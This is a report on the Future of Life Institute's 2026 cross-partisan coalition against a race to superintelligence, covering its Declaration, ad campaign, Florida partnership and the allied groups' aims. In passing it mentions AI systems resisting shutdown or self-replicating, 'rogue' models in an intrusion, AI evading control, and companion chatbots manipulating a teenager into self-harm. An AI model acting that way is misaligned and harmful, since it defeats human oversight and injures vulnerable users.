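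In its introduction, FLI said it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to superintelligence. In game theory, common knowledge requires that everyone know a fact and also know that the others know it. A conservative who keeps quiet about his worries over AI because he thinks only liberals share them may speak up once he sees Bannon's name near Rice's. The same day, FLI published a poll in which 64 percent of Americans agreed with the statement's position, to show politicians that voters shared the concern.

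Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* disclosed that FLI gives money to the site's publisher, so FLI helps pay for some of the journalism about its own campaign.

### The meeting in New Orleans

The one-sentence statement showed that left and right would oppose the same thing, but FLI had to bring them together to find out what they would support. Tegmark did much of the recruiting, and Weingarten says she and her colleagues spent a lot of time talking to him over several months. FLI tried the idea at a smaller meeting in Manhattan before holding the main one at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. Nguyen places the New Orleans meeting in early January 2026, but FLI's own documents date it January 26 to 28.

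About 90 people attended the meeting, and they learned who else was there only when they walked into the room. Church leaders and conservative academics sat beside union officials and progressive organizers. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else attended. This presumably helped guests whose supporters would have objected to the other people there. It also means that outsiders cannot check who argued for what or who compromised.

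FLI invited nobody from the large AI companies. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures program, called this "a very deliberate design choice". She had noticed that corporate views came to dominate other events on AI and society because of the companies' size and money. The decision was a sharp break from 2017, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind all endorsed the Asilomar principles. Aguirre said that former colleagues now ran corporations bent on beating their rivals. The drawback was that the industry had no chance to say which of the guests' demands it could meet.

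FLI has not released a guest list, but its web page for the event, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), names about 100 people, many with short biographies. Those named did not necessarily attend, but the list gives some idea of whom the organizers had in mind. It includes staff of the American Civil Liberties Union, the Heritage Foundation (the leading conservative think tank), the liberal Roosevelt Institute, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and Bannon's show *War Room*, as well as parents who campaign on child safety.

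The list is also less balanced than the publicity suggested. A dozen people on it worked for FLI, and another half dozen worked for a studio that seems to have run the event. Many others came from groups that already worked on AI risk, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for AI Safety and PauseAI US. Only a handful worked for plainly conservative organizations. Neither the Heritage Foundation nor the American Civil Liberties Union appears on the long list of organizational signatories that FLI later published alongside its poll.

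In the meeting's best-known result, 94 percent of those present approved even the least popular position in the Declaration. The guests had accepted an invitation from a group famous for wanting to restrain AI companies, and the companies were absent, so this near-unanimity is less surprising than it would be among 90 people picked at random from the same professions.

The participants were surprised, though. Joe Allen, a former *War Room* correspondent now at the advocacy group Humans First, expected more friction than he found. He told Nguyen that the group soon agreed that AI alone should not control lethal weapons, that companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment, and that AI should not have legal personhood. He compared the subject to poison in the water supply, which people oppose whatever their politics. Javorsky kept hearing guests say that they would lose "the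 luxury of debating" everything else if they got AI wrong.

How much the allies negotiated is hard to establish. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, wrote that they drafted the Declaration at several workshops and finalized it after the New Orleans gathering had met to ratify it. Weingarten helped with the drafting but could not attend. The principles on the event page match the published ones almost word for word. If the guests had that text in front of them, they changed very little, though FLI may have updated the page afterwards. The meeting seems to have been more about ratifying the text than negotiating it, and the allies may have settled their hardest disagreements by leaving things out.

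FLI then polled 1,004 likely voters on the principles, which they backed by wide margins, and published the Declaration on March 4. FLI told reporters that the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, had signed, but had to correct this because the signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body.

### What the Declaration asks for

The published text of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) gives the same number, but AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives 34. FLI's event page lists "Capability Honesty" twice, under "Keeping Humans in Charge" and "Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies", and AFP probably worked from a copy with the same repetition.

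| Heading | Principles | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping Humans in Charge | 7 | A ban on superintelligence until the Statement's two conditions are met; off-switches for powerful systems |
| Avoiding Concentration of Power | 6 | No AI monopolies; no bailouts for AI companies |
| Protecting the Human Experience | 7 | Safety tests for chatbots before release; labels on AI-generated content |
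| Human Agency and Liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; rights over personal data |
| Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies | 7 | Liability for defects; criminal penalties for some executives |

Many of the principles are so general that almost nobody would object, such as the principle that AI should solve "real problems". A few would change the industry a great deal. The ban on superintelligence is almost unaltered from the October statement. Another principle, "No Reckless Architectures", might take effect sooner. It rules out systems designed so that they can copy themselves, resist shutdown or "autonomously self-improve". This would prohibit at least the purest form of recursive self-improvement, though a company could try to avoid the ban by having a human approve each step.

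The allies also want independent reviewers, with the power to forbid a project, to examine any highly autonomous system before anyone develops it, unless people could clearly control it. With this demand, FLI returned to the pause letter's idea of stopping dangerous systems before they exist, after a 2023 licensing proposal that focused on keeping unsafe products off the market. The narrower demand for testing before release applies to chatbots and covers suicidal thoughts, worsening mental illness, the escalation of a crisis and "other known harms".

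The Declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", although FLI exists to reduce existential risk. It does not mention China, an international treaty, which agency would enforce the rules, or preemption, the question that most divided Congress from the states. It also omits discrimination by AI in hiring or policing, a central concern of many researchers who rejected the pause letter, and data centers, which Kleinman listed among voters' grievances eight months later.

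The most puzzling omission is autonomous weapons. FLI had campaigned against them since 2015, and Allen named them as one of the subjects the guests quickly agreed on. Yet the published text bars AI only from controlling weapons of mass destruction, so it would not cover an armed quadcopter that picks its own targets.

Economic policy is the clearest example of what the allies had to set aside. They agreed that people should share "broadly" in the wealth AI creates, but did not agree on taxes, wages or public ownership. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute attached its own statement with eight further policies, including stronger collective bargaining, protection for copyright and a voice for workers in research. It also objected to treating the spread of AI as inevitable. The Project Liberty Institute, a technology policy group, signed with a note that the provisions on liability and competition needed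 more work. According to the event page, signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, and FLI alone wrote the preamble.

By December 2026, 908 individuals and 313 organizations had signed the Declaration. The organizations range from large unions and national advocacy groups to a photographer, a travel website and a Christian school. Anyone can apply to sign through an online form. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reproduces a long list of signatories, which repeats some names and includes FLI itself and the Windfall Trust, one of its sister organizations. The total is therefore a poor guide to the alliance's strength, which depends far more on which organizations are willing to put staff and money behind the demands.

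One of the most prominent individual signatories is now Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and went on to run Microsoft's AI division. FLI kept executives like him out of the drafting but let them sign the Declaration. The "pro-human" label has also spread beyond the Declaration. Aguirre co-founded the separate Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organizations. Its founders make the familiar argument that no single organization can change the course of AI alone.

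### How one text joins chatbots to catastrophe

FLI's preamble connects the two kinds of danger with the phrase "race to replace". In FLI's account, companies first replace people as companions, counselors and caregivers, then in most jobs, and finally in making decisions. By the end, unaccountable institutions and their machines hold the power. A mother whose son confided in a chatbot, a worker who fears for her job and a scientist who fears a takeover can all find their worry in this sequence without believing that each stage leads to the next.

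The clause on personal liability also combines child safety with catastrophic risk, in a single sentence. Executives could face prison or other criminal penalties for banned systems aimed at children and for systems "causing catastrophic harm". This offers people who care only about children a strong deterrent, and gives those who care about catastrophe a precedent for holding executives personally responsible. The penalty would work much better for protecting children, because prosecutors can charge an executive after a chatbot has harmed a child, but punishment after the fact is of little use against a disaster that kills everyone. Legislators could also enact the part about children and drop the rest, and parents would still get the protection they asked for.

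Testing chatbots before release connects the two dangers less directly. Its stated purpose is to prevent suicide and mental illness. Cardinal & Pine quoted Aguirre's complaint that a company can release an AI system to several hundred million people when "nobody knows whether it increases suicidal ideation". Tegmark wants an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves medicines. An agency with the power to keep a chatbot off the market would need laboratories, inspectors and access to the companies' models, which it could later use to test for loss of control. But the phrase "other known harms" weakens the proposal, because a company could argue that the tests need not cover an AI taking control from humanity, which nobody has yet observed.

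The Declaration addresses existential risk under a heading about monopolies, just after clauses on bailouts and shared prosperity. Its principle "Avoid Societal Lock-In" forbids AI development that would "irreversibly limit our agency over our future", which describes an existential risk short of extinction. A progressive who worries about corporate power can support this principle without having heard of superintelligence, and FLI can count that support as agreement with its central aim. Both readings are honest, but they would lead to different laws. Breaking up a dominant AI company might satisfy the progressive while leaving several smaller companies racing toward the same dangerous system.

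### "Protect What's Human"

FLI had already begun taking this message to voters. Protect What's Human, its advertising campaign of up to $8 million, began on February 9, less than two weeks after the New Orleans meeting. FLI planned to start by spending six or seven figures in each of the five states. In North Carolina it spent $1.2 million on television, streaming and online advertisements.

The campaign opened with two 60-second films. "Hands" shows farmers and carpenters at work and tells viewers that "our hands built America". The narrator says that tools have always made people stronger and faster, but that a machine cannot take pride in a day's work or teach a son right from wrong. "Wisdom" is aimed at parents. According to *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026), its narrator asks whether children will still grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents,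 and whether they will be able to think for themselves. The campaign's slogan is "Protect what's human, regulate AI".

The films seem designed for people who would not normally listen to an AI safety group. They mention work, family and patriotism, and the parts of the two scripts that FLI and reporters quote don't refer to superintelligence or extinction. That fits the Seismic Foundation's finding that the public worries more about jobs and relationships than about those risks. Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide, endorsed the campaign and took a prominent part in it. She told the press that AI had entered children's lives, often without their parents realizing it.

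Aguirre was more direct in interviews. He told Cardinal & Pine that AI threatened "the human race as a whole" and that people had "a year or two to get a handle on things". He wanted independent safety tests before release as a "bare minimum". Viewers who agreed with the advertisements therefore accepted that the government should regulate AI, but not necessarily his timetable or his main reason for urgency.

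FLI said it chose the states for their politics and economies. Several were considering AI laws, Hardin wrote, and FLI told AFP that people there were already feeling AI's economic effects. All five also elected a US senator in November 2026, and in four of them the incumbent was retiring. FLI could not favor a candidate in any of those races, but it could make AI an issue the candidates had to discuss.

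## What conservatives, religious groups, progressives and unions want from the alliance

Most of FLI's allies had a quarrel with the technology industry before FLI approached them. The speeches, letters and press statements they wrote for their own followers are a better guide to that quarrel than the Declaration, because everyone signed the same words. Few of these speeches, letters and statements put human extinction first. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, FLI's new allies "don't necessarily share" the most extreme fears of the AI safety movement, which is an understatement for the unions in particular.

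### Populist conservatives

Steve Bannon sees AI mainly as a question of who governs. In an interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), he asked "Who controls the country?" and said that either "the tech bros" or the American people would run things. He also expects AI to destroy jobs, starting with office work. In The Harvard Salient's *An Interview with Steve Bannon*, he predicted that the entry-level jobs people usually hold in their twenties would soon disappear. He calls himself a Luddite, meaning that he admires the aims of the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s.

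AI companies often argue that China will win if American regulators hold them back. Bannon told the Salient that the "oligarchs" use this threat to fend off antitrust enforcement and to ask for public money. Yet he is more hostile to China than most of the companies. At FLI's Pro-Human Assembly in September 2026, he urged the United States to "quarantine every aspect" of AI from the Chinese Communist Party and keep it from getting American chips, either legally or on the black market (Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). His two positions are reasonably consistent, because if China could not build advanced AI without American chips, the companies would lose one of their best arguments against regulation at home. Sanders, who had just left the same stage, wants a treaty with Beijing instead.

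Bannon thinks Congress would take too long to pass a law. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told the assembly, "This is going to have to be executive action." Humans First, the conservative group where Joe Allen now works, had already sent Trump a letter on May 15, 2026, that Bannon and about 60 others had signed. The signers asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous models before companies release them. Curi reported that even the administration officials who favored testing had backed away from requiring approval.

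The signatories compared advanced AI to nuclear systems and aviation, which the government already controls closely. They named bioweapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and the manipulation of financial markets as dangers. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* adds threats to elections and the military, and WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* mentions children, workers and the American "way of life". Most of these disasters would come from people misusing AI, whereas FLI worries most about AI that escapes human control. But the conservatives' objection to "unelected elites" who experiment on the public is almost the same as FLI's complaint about "unelected tech leaders" in its pause letter.

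Jason Van Beek of FLI signed the letter, so it is not fully independent evidence of what conservatives think. In *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), the Washington Examiner asked whether Amy Kremer, the Tea Party activist who chairs Humans First, was the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement that effective altruists had started. That is a fair question about Humans First, but it matters less for Bannon, who by then had been warning his audience about AI and jobs for more than a year.

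Bannon also takes the long-term danger more seriously than most conservatives do. He told Blaze Media that AI was "the central issue of our time" and that, past a certain point, "you can't unwind this." His reasons are partly religious. He believes that people who build AI are trying to take God's place, and he calls their work "summoning the demon", a phrase Musk made famous in 2014. Other populists seem to think more about work. A White House correspondent for The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, told Bannon on his show that the populists competing for Trump's attention were focused on protecting jobs and rebuilding manufacturing.

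Glenn Beck signed both the Statement on Superintelligence and the Declaration. In *Dark Future*, his 2023 book with Justin Haskins, he warned that governments and large corporations would use AI and other new technologies to control ordinary people. His main fear in the book was of powerful people with AI, a concern close to Bannon's question about who governs. The ban on superintelligence would address both that fear and FLI's.

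### Social conservatives

The Institute for Family Studies, which researches marriage and child-rearing, was one of the few plainly conservative organizations to back the Declaration. Michael Toscano, who directs its technology program, wanted AI to work for the family, the American worker and the common good. He accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families" (Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). Transhumanists believe people should use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. Many social conservatives see transhumanism as a revolt against human nature, and chatbots that imitate friends or lovers as an early form of it.

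Rachel Bovard, one of the best-known conservative activists on AI, told Blaze Media that she welcomes AI as a tool but objects to it as a substitute for human knowledge, relationships or craft. She also wants America to stay ahead of its adversaries. She says she is not "a complete doomer", and worries more about chatbots that corrupt their users than about extinction.

These conservatives most fear a future in which machines have replaced parents, friends and workers, though everyone might still be alive. FLI would call that an existential catastrophe too if people could never reverse it, so the two sides' concerns overlap. But a law on companion chatbots alone would give social conservatives much of what they ask for.

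Bovard also told a conservative conference in 2025 that "coalitions are only means, not ends," and she does not want the investor Peter Thiel to lead her coalition because he does not share her values. A social conservative who thinks this way could work with FLI for years and leave as soon as it stopped being useful.

Among Republicans in Congress, Josh Hawley of Missouri has one of the records closest to FLI's program. Two years after he and Blumenthal published their licensing plan, they introduced bills to keep AI companions away from minors and to make developers submit their most advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing. In September 2026 he wrote to Sam Altman about the intrusion at Hugging Face. He asked OpenAI 16 questions, said a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate, and called the company's conduct "reckless" (LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel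 US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). He also demanded details of other cases of "AI models going rogue".

Hawley is unusually close to FLI's main concern, since he is asking about loss of control as well as harm to children. Yet FLI did not name him among the prominent backers of the Declaration. He took up licensing in 2023, well before FLI began recruiting conservatives, and his interest in the subject does not seem to depend on the alliance.

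### The Florida partnership

Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, has worked more closely with FLI than any other governor. In December 2025 he proposed an "AI Bill of Rights" for his state. Greenberg Traurig's *Florida Gov. Ron DeSantis Announces Proposed Citizens Bill of Rights* (2025) lists data privacy, parental controls, consumer protection and limits on the use of a person's name, image or likeness without consent. DeSantis also wanted to stop residents from paying for very large data centers and to let local governments refuse them.

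DeSantis's proposals put him at odds with Republicans in Washington, who were trying to stop states from regulating AI. Route Fifty's *‘Age of darkness and deceit’* (2025) reports that he called a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws "overreach" and thought it might be unconstitutional. Less than a week after Trump signed an executive order against such laws, DeSantis held a public discussion with a mother who said an AI platform had encouraged her son to take his own life (News4JAX's *Gov. DeSantis holds roundtable in Jupiter* (2025)).

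FLI's founders took part in a similar event on March 6, 2026. An automated summary of the meeting, Citizen Portal's *Mother describes near-loss of son after AI chatbot interactions, urges survivor supports* (2026), reports the testimony of a mother of four from East Texas. In 2023 her son began using a chatbot that its makers marketed as safe for young people. Within months he was having daily panic attacks, had lost about 20 pounds and was harming himself. He later spent nine months in residential treatment. The family's parental controls and screen-time limits had not protected him, and the therapists they saw did not know how to recognize or treat the problem. She asked for help for survivors, training for teachers and clinicians, and legal protection for children. Max Tegmark and Meia Chita-Tegmark then explained how a chatbot can quickly build rapport with vulnerable users and manipulate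 them.

Three days later DeSantis directed state agencies to work with FLI on two projects. In *Governor DeSantis Directs Florida State Agencies to Partner with Future of Life*, Hardin (2026) calls this the first formal partnership between a governor's office and a leading AI safety organization.

One project is a training curriculum for crisis counselors, meant to teach licensed mental health professionals to recognize when conversations with AI have contributed to distress, emotional dependency or harmful behavior, especially in minors, and to give them clinical tools for responding. FLI would contribute its knowledge of harm from AI, and state agencies would help develop the material. FLI said no government had trained counselors for this before.

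The other is a form on a state website where anyone, including parents, guardians, teachers and counselors, could report an injury they believe an AI product caused. Officials would analyze the reports, which are meant to inform future laws and regulations in Florida and in Washington.

Both projects respond to the Texas mother's account of a family with no one to report to and unprepared therapists. DeSantis said that companion apps were "targeting our kids" and "destroying families". Chita-Tegmark, who studies child development and how people interact with AI, said these systems were "designed to emotionally hook users". Aguirre praised the governor for not waiting for another tragedy and called the partnership "prohuman policy in action".

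The form could be quite useful, within limits. Drug regulators collect similar voluntary reports once a medicine is on sale, and these sometimes reveal a danger that trials missed. Such reports cannot show how common a harm is, because most people who suffer one never report it and some who report one are wrong about the cause. The form would be better at finding cases for investigators and legislators to follow up. The curriculum depends a lot on the state agencies and the clinicians they bring in, since FLI is not a clinical organization.

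In March these were still plans. FLI gave no launch date for the form and said that training timelines and the names of the participating agencies would follow in the coming months. The partnership is good evidence that a prominent Republican was willing to work openly with FLI, but little evidence of whether anyone in Florida is safer.

Neither project deals with superintelligence, and DeSantis did not mention extinction when he announced them. He gained scientific support for state action on AI while the president opposed it. FLI gained an official role in a large Republican state without needing a vote in its legislature. FLI could hope that a state used to collecting reports about chatbots would later collect them about other AI failures, but the announcement was almost entirely about companion apps.

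### Religious groups

FLI was working with evangelical leaders well before the New Orleans meeting. On May 21, 2025, Johnnie Moore, leader of the Congress of Christian Leaders, and Samuel Rodriguez, president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, sent Trump an open letter about AI. FLI's representatives passed the letter to journalists, according to Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. The text is on one of FLI's websites (Future of Life Institute, *Christianity in the Age of AI*, 2025). Later signatories include Doug Clay, head of the Assemblies of God, and Tim Clinton, president of the American Association of Christian Counselors.

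FLI's promotion of the letter is surprising because its leaders still regard the AI race as the main source of danger, and FLI had called for a pause two years earlier. Moore and Rodriguez addressed Trump as "the AI President" and wrote that Divine Providence had put him in office to guide the technology. They did not want AI to slow down, and told him America had to win the race: "There is no alternative. We must win."

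The two ministers drew a line that FLI could accept. They welcomed powerful tools for medicine and other practical uses, but rejected "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Moore could therefore sign the Statement on Superintelligence five months later without contradicting himself. But a country racing toward more powerful tools may not notice when it has built the kind of machine the ministers reject, and the letter proposed no way to tell when that had happened. Its main request was for an advisory council, or an existing body with similar authority, that would include people of faith and consider what AI should do as well as what it can do.

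Their deeper objection concerns the purpose of human life. Moore and Rodriguez wrote that nearly all religious traditions warn against "a world where work is no longer necessary", which is the world many technologists promise. Even an AI that did everyone's job safely and cheaply would trouble these pastors. When their letter mentions extinction, they mostly cite other people's warnings, including AI researchers' fears of "massive human suffering" and Altman's remark that AI might end the world. They write more about dignity, wisdom and the limits of human power.

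Religious leaders have organized on AI in other settings. On October 23, 2025, the day after FLI published its superintelligence statement, Moore and Walter Kim signed a joint declaration with other Christian and Jewish leaders at a summit in Rome hosted by the American Security Foundation. The signatories wanted AI to preserve human dignity, prevent harm and stay under human control, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*.

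Catholic leaders reached similar conclusions from their own teaching. Perrigo quotes a January 2025 Vatican document that calls it idolatry to put something man-made in God's place. The document suggests that AI may be more seductive than older idols because it can speak, or at least seem to. The US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) wrote to Congress that AI must serve humanity and the common good. One of its archbishops, Borys Gudziak, was especially worried about workers. The bishops have campaigned separately from FLI, which suggests that religious concern about AI arose independently of FLI.

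### Progressives

Bernie Sanders has spent his career attacking the political power of the very rich, and he makes much the same case about AI. At the Pro-Human Assembly he warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and make it harder for young people to find work. He said that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties and that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie". He also challenged the heads of AI companies to stop funding super PACs that attack candidates who favor strong rules.

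Sanders has also moved closer to FLI on catastrophic risk than almost any other politician in the alliance. A week before the assembly, he held a Senate briefing on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI, with invited speakers Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. He also appeared in a popular video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, whose nonprofit, Palisade Research, studies how AI systems can evade human control. "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes," he said at the assembly. He wants Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to agree to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In his speeches, he now gives roughly equal weight to job losses and the danger to humanity.

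Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, is Sanders's House partner on a bill to ban superintelligence. He told the assembly that Congress was "closer than ever to breaking the dam" on AI protections. Elizabeth Warren, the Democratic senator from Massachusetts, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. Her interest in AI began with concerns about money and corporate power, and in late 2025 she had asked the White House whether taxpayers might have to rescue OpenAI. FLI's allies later put a ban on such bailouts in the Declaration.

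Ralph Nader and Public Citizen, the consumer group he founded, both signed the Declaration. Nader made his name in the 1960s by attacking carmakers for selling dangerous vehicles, and in 2022 he urged regulators to order Tesla to remove its "Full Self-Driving" software from its cars. Given that record, he probably sees AI as another product that companies have released before making it safe.

Progressive Democrats of America, which urged Sanders to run for president as a Democrat in 2016, sent its head, Alan Minsky, to New Orleans. He told Nguyen that Altman and Musk were flippant about several threats to ordinary people. He listed the mental decline of a population that lives online, the unequal distribution of wealth, and contempt for the idea that protection comes before profit, and only then mentioned existential risk, which he said the executives no longer "even blink at". He treated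 the possible end of humanity mainly as further proof of how little the executives care about anyone else. Minsky was also far too hopeful in saying that he could foresee no political opposition to the Declaration from left or right.

Progressives therefore have a concern that technical safety alone would not settle. Even if one company built a superintelligence and proved that it would always obey its owner, Sanders and Minsky would see an oligarch with unlimited power. For people like them, "strong public buy-in" may be the more important of the two conditions in the proposed ban.

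### Unions

The American Federation of Teachers came to the alliance through its work on AI in schools. Randi Weingarten told Nguyen that FLI's outlook was remarkably similar to the union's own "common sense guardrails" for classrooms, and that the two organizations had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". She wants a broad group of organizations to insist that humanity stay at the center of AI, and to force the government to act if it won't act on its own.

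Her union is willing to have AI in schools, and in July 2025 it announced a $23 million academy to train teachers to use it, with funding from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. One of FLI's most important allies has therefore accepted money that FLI would refuse. This is consistent with the union's aims, because it wants teachers to have a say in how schools use AI and can get some of that by dealing with the companies directly.

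The AFL-CIO Tech Institute was more guarded. In its statement attached to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, it supported the "spirit" of the principles and added that work is "an essential element of human dignity". Moore and Rodriguez had told Trump something very similar, but the institute's practical demands were quite different. Besides collective bargaining and copyright, it asked for limits on harmful uses of AI at work, better training for workers, openness about how employers and others use AI, good practice in government purchasing, and protection of workers' civil rights.

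The institute also quietly disagrees with FLI about what AI can do. It wrote that people must recognize the technology's limitations, and that AI does not replace the knowledge and hands-on experience that many jobs require. FLI's case for a ban depends on its expectation that AI will soon outperform people at nearly everything. If the institute is right, an employer who replaces skilled workers with AI is making a bad decision, and a union can fight it at the bargaining table. Bargaining will not be enough for long if AI advances as FLI expects. Both organizations can oppose replacing workers today, but they would prepare for very different futures.

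SAG-AFTRA, the union of American film and television performers, fought over AI in its 2023 strike, before it endorsed the Declaration. Actors demanded that studios get their consent and pay them before using digital copies of their faces and voices, and they won contract terms on both demands. The Declaration calls for labels on AI-generated content but has no clause on a person's likeness. The proposal from DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, did include one.

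Extinction is a very low priority for the unions, if it is one at all. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's statement does not mention it, and Weingarten talked to Nguyen about schools and pressure on legislators. Unions are still valuable to FLI because they have millions of members, experienced lobbyists and local branches, none of which FLI has.

### The workers' letter

FLI has also supported demands from other groups. In the spring of 2026 it signed a letter about AI in the workplace. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, led the effort with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, We Build Progress and Workshop. Forty organizations had backed the letter when they delivered it to Congress. FLI and the charity Oxfam America joined afterwards, on or shortly before May 7, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*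 (2026).

The signatories, including FLI, argued that employers had for years used automated systems in ways that hurt workers, and that AI was making this worse. They listed threats to workers' rights, privacy and economic security, and the risk of discrimination, which the Declaration leaves out. They asked Congress to set national worker protections as "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further. The document dealt entirely with present harms and did not mention extinction or superintelligence.

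FLI's signature on the letter is modest evidence that it takes up its allies' causes. It signed only after the letter had gone to members of Congress, and signing that late required almost nothing of FLI. Two other AI safety groups, Encode AI (formerly Encode Justice) and Americans for Responsible Innovation, had signed before delivery. FLI also had its own interest in the demand about state law, because states have passed most of the AI safety rules in the United States. It would be much stronger evidence if FLI spent money or political capital on a labor bill unrelated to catastrophic risk.

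The letter brought FLI closer to the main body of American unions. The AFL-CIO itself, which had not signed the Declaration, was an original signatory of the letter, as were the Service Employees International Union and the Communications Workers of America.

FLI also took a political risk, because the letter's signatories accused the Trump administration of "doing the bidding of tech oligarchs". About a week later, Van Beek's name appeared on the Humans First letter, which praised Trump's "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership". FLI needs both kinds of ally and speaks to each in language the other would reject. So far this has worked, perhaps because both already distrust the same companies.

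### The groups compared

The table simplifies, since no group is unanimous. Its last column is partly an inference from what members of each group have publicly opposed.

| Group | Main reason | Main demand | Weight given to existential risk | What it would refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Populist conservatives | Power of technology companies; lost jobs | Government approval of powerful models before release | High for Bannon, lower for most others | Any deal that leaves China with American AI technology |
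| Social conservatives | Children, family and human nature | Protection from companion chatbots | Low, though Hawley asks about loss of control | AI as a substitute for human relationships |
| Religious groups | Human dignity and the purpose of work | AI that remains a tool under human control | Moderate, behind dignity | Machines nobody can control; for some evangelicals, also a general slowdown |
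| Progressives | Oligarchy and inequality | Democratic control; a pause on advanced AI | High for Sanders and Casar, lower for Minsky | Bailouts, and rules that the industry writes for itself |
| Unions | Jobs, rights and the dignity of work | A say for workers in how employers use AI | Very low or none | A weak federal law that overrides stronger state ones |

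## The case against the campaign from the White House, congressional leaders and industry

The campaign's most powerful opponents made their case over a few days in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had just resigned, warning that runaway AI could end the world. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies and governments to slow down. He thought AI might be able to run swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. President Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, rejected a slowdown on September 13, and Johnson did so again on September 15, the day of FLI's Pro-Human Assembly.

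Trump and Johnson were mostly answering the executives, so they argued against a general slowdown more than against a ban on superintelligence. Their objections still apply to much of what FLI wants, and people in the industry have raised others.

### A pause would hand the lead to China

Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Johnson told CNN that Congress could not impose a moratorium because "China will overlap us". He wanted the heads of AI companies to meet with Congress and work out "the right balance", as *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026) reports. Two days later he said that losing the lead would have serious national security implications "for every American family", according to the Dominican Republic Post's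 *US speaker rejects AI pause, warns of losing edge to China* (2026).

The argument is stronger than these short remarks suggest. An American law cannot bind a Chinese laboratory, so if the United States stopped and China did not, someone would still build the dangerous system, only later and under an authoritarian government. That would be a bad result even if FLI is right about the danger, which is why some people who share its fears also worry about China. In the same essay in which he called for a slowdown, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". Amy Kremer of Humans First, one of the conservative groups closest to FLI, said on the day of Johnson's CNN interview that guardrails should also make sure "China doesn't win the AI race".

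FLI still replies, as it did in 2023, that nobody wins by building an uncontrollable system. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Tegmark called the contest a suicide race. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) describes how two rivals might stop together. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could cap the computing power that goes into any one system and require the chips to include hardware that enforces the cap. Each country could then check on the other without trusting it. The idea is promising but largely untested, and it would work less well if China learned to make its own comparable chips.

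Much of the dispute depends on whether the country that first built a superintelligence could control it. If it could, each country would do better by building one whatever the other did, and an agreement would hold only with strict verification. If neither could control one, neither would gain anything by being first, and each would mainly need to know that the other understood this. A government that is unsure will probably keep racing in case control is possible.

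Johnson's argument is strongest for AI that falls short of superintelligence. Better tools for hacking or designing weapons give a country an advantage now, whatever happens later. FLI's ban would in principle allow such tools, but the training runs that produce them could also produce superintelligence, and nobody can say beforehand which run would. A ban with a sensible safety margin would therefore reduce the United States' lead.

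### Would China agree to anything?

Johnson's case also assumes that China would carry on regardless. The two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks achieved little. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, since Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had then gone more than two years without official talks on the subject.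 Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks practical cooperation can exist alongside competition.

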